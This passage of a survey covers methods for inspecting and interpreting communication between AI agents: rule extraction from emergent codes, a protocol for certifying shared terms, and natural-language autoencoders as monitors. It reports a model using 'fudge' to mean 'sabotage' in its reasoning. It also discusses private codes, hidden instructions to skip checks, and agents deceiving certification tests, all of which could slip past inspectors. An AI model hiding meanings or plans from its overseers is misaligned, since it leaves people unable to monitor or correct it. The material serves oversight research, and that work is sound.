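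An inspector may also lack some of the information the agents have. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) presents an algorithm that reconstructs the missing information.

### Extracting rules automatically

A list of rules may be more useful than a translation when a code has regular parts. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, extract such rules from the messages of a referential game. Their algorithm works as follows:

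1. It groups the messages by one property of the picture, such as the first shape.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions go together, it records them as one pattern.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, because these convey nothing about the property.

The researchers trained populations of ten teachers and ten learners on two sets of pictures. The ranges below cover three ways of processing the pictures.

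| Pictures | Learners' accuracy | Rules found per teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Two simple shapes and their relative position | 24–36% | 6–10 |
| Photographs of people, animals and round objects | 94–95% | 12–25 |

For one group of teachers trained on shapes, the algorithm found that the symbols in seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three conveyed features such as whether both shapes were filled. No symbol conveyed the shapes' relative position, which an inspector reading messages one at a time could easily miss.

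The photographs produced more successful codes but less useful rules. In one code, a whole string of symbols stood for "skateboarding", and its parts had no separate meanings. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may work poorly on such codes. It also finds only properties that a person has thought to list. For the shapes, they kept only messages that made up at least 15% of those for a given combination, so the analysis would have missed a rare message with a special meaning. The rules connect messages to pictures, which is positive signalling. To find out whether the learner uses these connections, a researcher would still have to change the symbols and watch what the learner does.

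Translation and rules both depend on people having a suitable concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers could then find a representation and show that it affects behaviour, but be unable to say what it means. It is an open question whether trained models contain such representations.

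### Does it convey the same thing in new situations?

An interpretation of a code can fit every recorded message and still fail on the next one. For example, symbols that seemed to name objects in photographs worked almost as well on random noise.

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose testing terms before agents rely on them. In their example, one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first agent means any concern and the second means only severe cases, the system fails and neither agent reports a problem.

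The protocol shows both agents the same events and asks whether a term applies. Each agent can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and a public ledger records the answers. Let $k$ be the number of events on which both take a side, $\hat p$ the share of those on which they contradict each other, and $z$ a constant that sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The protocol computes an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction:

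$$u=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2k}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

A term is certified if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and both agents take a side often enough. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 events in which both take a side, even if they never contradict each other. Two contradictions in 100 such events give an upper limit $u$ of 5.9%, which is too high. For important decisions, the agents use only certified terms.

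In simulations with six colour words, this reduced disagreement by 72% when the agents differed moderately and by 96% when their meanings were random.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms | Certified terms out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

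The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because the protocol certified no terms in 95 of the 100 runs with random meanings. Refusing was the right result, but it left the agents without any certified terms to communicate with.

Schoenegger and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of a small language model to moderate online content by different standards. Their disagreement on 50 new events fell by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. Only the terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed the test, so the agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator would find it hard to work without.

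The statistical guarantee covers only events like those tested and agents that haven't changed since the tests. When the researchers changed one simulated agent after certification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% until a new round of tests removed the affected term. Agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still disagree on "high-risk". The protocol also assumes that agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably can't sustain deception during the tests, but they suggest timing tests randomly and keeping test events secret as agents improve.

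Agreement between two agents doesn't show that people would agree with them. The translation agents that used "punk" for "child" would have passed a test of agreement, because both applied the word to the same pictures. Replacing one agent with a person would expose this kind of error in single terms, but it wouldn't reveal what an agent conveys by choosing one true term over another.

### Would an inspector notice a hidden meaning?

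Ordinary words can have private meanings even within one model. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a finding by Schoen and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. A reader who took the word in its usual sense would underestimate how harmful the plan was.

Lazaridou and colleagues detected pragmatic drift by comparing how often the partner and humans succeeded on the same messages. But this comparison doesn't reveal rare private messages well. If people miss the private meaning of 1% of messages in a game with two pictures, their success rate falls by only half a percentage point, because they still guess half of those correctly. When people succeed about 90% of the time, a margin of error of half a point requires about 14,000 human judgements.

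Differences between individual games can also cancel out in the average. Suppose people and the partner each find the target in 92 of 100 games, but never fail in the same game. The gap between their average scores is zero, although the partner understood eight messages that people did not. Comparing the results game by game would reveal those eight messages. No comparison of scores can reveal that a message also conveys something unrelated to the target, such as an instruction to skip a later check.

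Conversely, people may do worse than the partner even when they can read the code, because the partner is better at recognising birds or comparing colours. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) compares success between agents and people with success between two people, which takes account of how hard the pictures are for humans. It tested the agents' descriptions in 1,000 games with human listeners.

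Changing the message could help reveal a code that scores can't. If "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny has a hat" are both true of both pictures, a researcher could swap one for the other and see whether the learner changes its choice. A change would suggest that the learner isn't relying on the ordinary meaning of the sentences. This test requires access to the learner and a good guess about which sentences to swap.

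### Can inspection tools replace readable codes?

If a tool can explain any message, developers may not need to make agents write messages that people can read. Agents could exchange vectors directly, avoiding the loss of accuracy that sometimes comes with readable solutions. A tool might even reveal more than a readable message, because a message contains only what the teacher puts into it.

The most developed candidates are natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes another model's internal activity in English and a second reconstructs the activity from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises tests on three Claude models in which the descriptions were readable and informative. The method can also turn up concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026)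 extended it to several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims.

However, researchers train the describer and the reconstructor jointly, so the tool could develop a private code of its own. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the reconstruction score can't rule this out. Let $V$ be the describer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any relabelling of texts. Then

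$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V.$$

If $\sigma$ swaps true claims for false ones, the reconstruction is equally good but the reader is misled. Training starts from descriptions written by another language model, which should favour ordinary meanings, but the score does not reward keeping them.

Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The reader, a language model, read the description of one moment in a conversation and had to pick a true account of the conversation over versions with one or two altered claims. A score of 0% meant that the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% meant that the reader always chose correctly. The reader scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen's activity and about 25% with descriptions of Gemma's. With the transcript itself, it scored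 92–100%.

The descriptions failed to separate true accounts from false ones for both Qwen and Gemma, but a private code was not the main reason. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the other pair understood the descriptions as well as the describer's own partner did. For Gemma, the partner did 12 percentage points better than the outsider on the original wording, so that pair shared some private conventions.

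Transcripts can't settle every question, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer. A simple classifier could detect when it had from the model's internal activity, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. More training may not solve such problems, since Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training but that long training could worsen some of them.

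Each new pair of agents may also need its code decoded separately, since a glossary for one pair may be useless for the next. Levy and colleagues repeated the same game from different random starting points and translated each resulting code. How well a translation worked for a given picture in one run was almost unrelated to how well it worked in another, which they take as evidence that each run had developed its own code.

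The effort of inspection depends on how many different codes there are. A company may run thousands of identical copies of one model, and inspectors could decode their shared code once and use the result for every copy until the next update. Agents that start from the same language model may also keep much of its vocabulary, as the success of Qwen's outside reader suggests. But an inspector can't know in advance how much has changed, and would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each round of training.
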